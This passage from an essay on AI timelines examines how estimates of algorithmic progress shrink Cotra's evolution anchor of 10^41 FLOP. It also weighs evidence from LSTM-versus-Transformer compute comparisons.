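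The amount of computation required can fall much faster than Cotra assumed. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of algorithmic progress from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The highest comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky founded. It estimates that the minimum computation needed to match an earlier model fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025.

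Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. Hans Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a lower rate, about 1.6-fold a year, if the data and model size stay the same. The table applies these rates to the evolution anchor for the six years from 2020 to 2026, without Cotra's minimum.

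| Yearly improvement | Total over six years | What remains of 10^41 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold (Cotra's rate for this anchor) | 8-fold | 10^40 |
| 1.6-fold (Gundlach) | 17-fold | 6 × 10^39 |
| 3-fold (Alexander's retrospective) | 730-fold | 10^38 |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI) | a million-fold | 10^35 |
| 60-fold (MIRI's highest) | 5 × 10^10-fold | 2 × 10^30 |

The falling anchor still depends on evolution, because evolution's total sets its starting point. But biology gives no reason why 2020 should be the year when engineers search exactly as efficiently as natural selection did. Extending Cotra's rate backwards implies that engineers in 1990 would have needed 3 × 10^45 FLOP. If a forecaster in 1990 had instead started at 10^41 and applied the same rate, the requirement for 2020 would have been 3 × 10^36. (This ignores the minimum, which would have kept it there from then on, or close to it.)

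The growth rate also affects the date much more than the count of animals does. At 10.7-fold growth a year, raising the estimate of evolution's total tenfold would delay the date by about a year. Without Cotra's minimum, effective compute would take 31 years to grow from GPT-3's level to 10^41 FLOP at the rate she and Davidson expected, but 17 years at the rate in Epoch AI's data. The dates derived from the falling anchor therefore depend mostly on recent AI research and spending, rather than on evolution.

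Some improvements in AI training wouldn't help engineers repeat evolution's search. Epoch AI thinks much of the measured progress comes from better data, including data made by other AI models. DistilBERT, for example, kept 97% of the abilities of a larger model, BERT, with 3% of its training compute, because it learned from BERT. Engineers re-running natural selection from the first neurons would have no larger model to learn from. The rate of progress for language models may therefore be too high for an anchor that assumes engineers search from scratch.

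The upper bound of 10^41 FLOP doesn't depend on algorithmic progress. If that much was enough with the methods of 2020, it will still be enough later, because engineers can keep using those methods. Lowering the bound to 10^36 requires also assuming that new methods will reduce the computation needed for a search that nobody has tried. Someone could therefore be 90% confident in the original bound and much less confident in the lower one.

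### Could old methods match new ones?

Yudkowsky's test of algorithmic progress was to ask whether old methods could match new ones with a modest increase in computation. Besides the Go example, Astral Codex Ten quotes a test using GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Yudkowsky says that Cotra's assumptions imply a network using only pre-Transformer methods could reach GPT-2's level with about twice the computation. (The Transformer is the network design from 2017 that most language models now use.)

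In the same exchange, Vanessa Kosoy asked whether any amount of computation would let a chatbot like Eliza, a 1960s program that matched a user's words to scripted replies, compete with GPT-3. It wouldn't, because Eliza can't use more computation to learn. Mark Xu pointed to a better way to measure the difference, which is to compare Transformers with LSTMs, an earlier type of network that processes text one step at a time.

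*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares how much computation LSTMs and Transformers need to predict text equally well. In experiments on models with between about 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy standard, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. By extending the trend, the paper estimates a gap of about 77-fold at the scale of 2017's training runs. For the change from LSTMs to early Transformers alone, it estimates a gap of 352-fold at the scale of 2023's training runs.

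GPT-2 came out between those dates, so these estimates suggest that an LSTM would have needed roughly a hundred times as much computation to match it. Yudkowsky was right that a factor of two is far too low. But the estimates also suggest that some old methods, unlike Eliza, can catch up with enough computation.

The extrapolation is very uncertain. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, but the conclusions extend to around 10^23 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues also found little earlier research on training large LSTMs, and better settings might reduce the gap.

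Their results also challenge the way Cotra separated algorithmic progress from growth in computation. By their extrapolation, the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text together account for 88% of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both changes helped more in larger training runs, so a company could appear to make steady algorithmic progress just by using the same two ideas on a larger scale.

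Scale dependence makes past rates of algorithmic progress less reliable for forecasting. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls it weak evidence that inferences from past progress are invalid. If training compute stopped growing, much of the measured algorithmic progress might stop too. Epoch AI doubts that scale explains all of this progress, because AI abilities kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

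The experiments also offer a rough comparison for how c changes with the size of a search. The estimated gap between LSTMs and Transformers grew from about 8-fold in training runs of about 10^15 FLOP to 352-fold at about 10^22 FLOP, which corresponds to an s of about 0.2. Epoch AI's estimates from the same experiments are 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP, which correspond to an s of about 0.4. If c started at 1,000 for a search of 10^21 FLOP and grew at these rates, engineers would need between 10^30 and 10^34 FLOP to match evolution's search. But LSTMs and Transformers both learn by gradient descent, so the gap between gradient descent and natural selection could grow at a very different rate.
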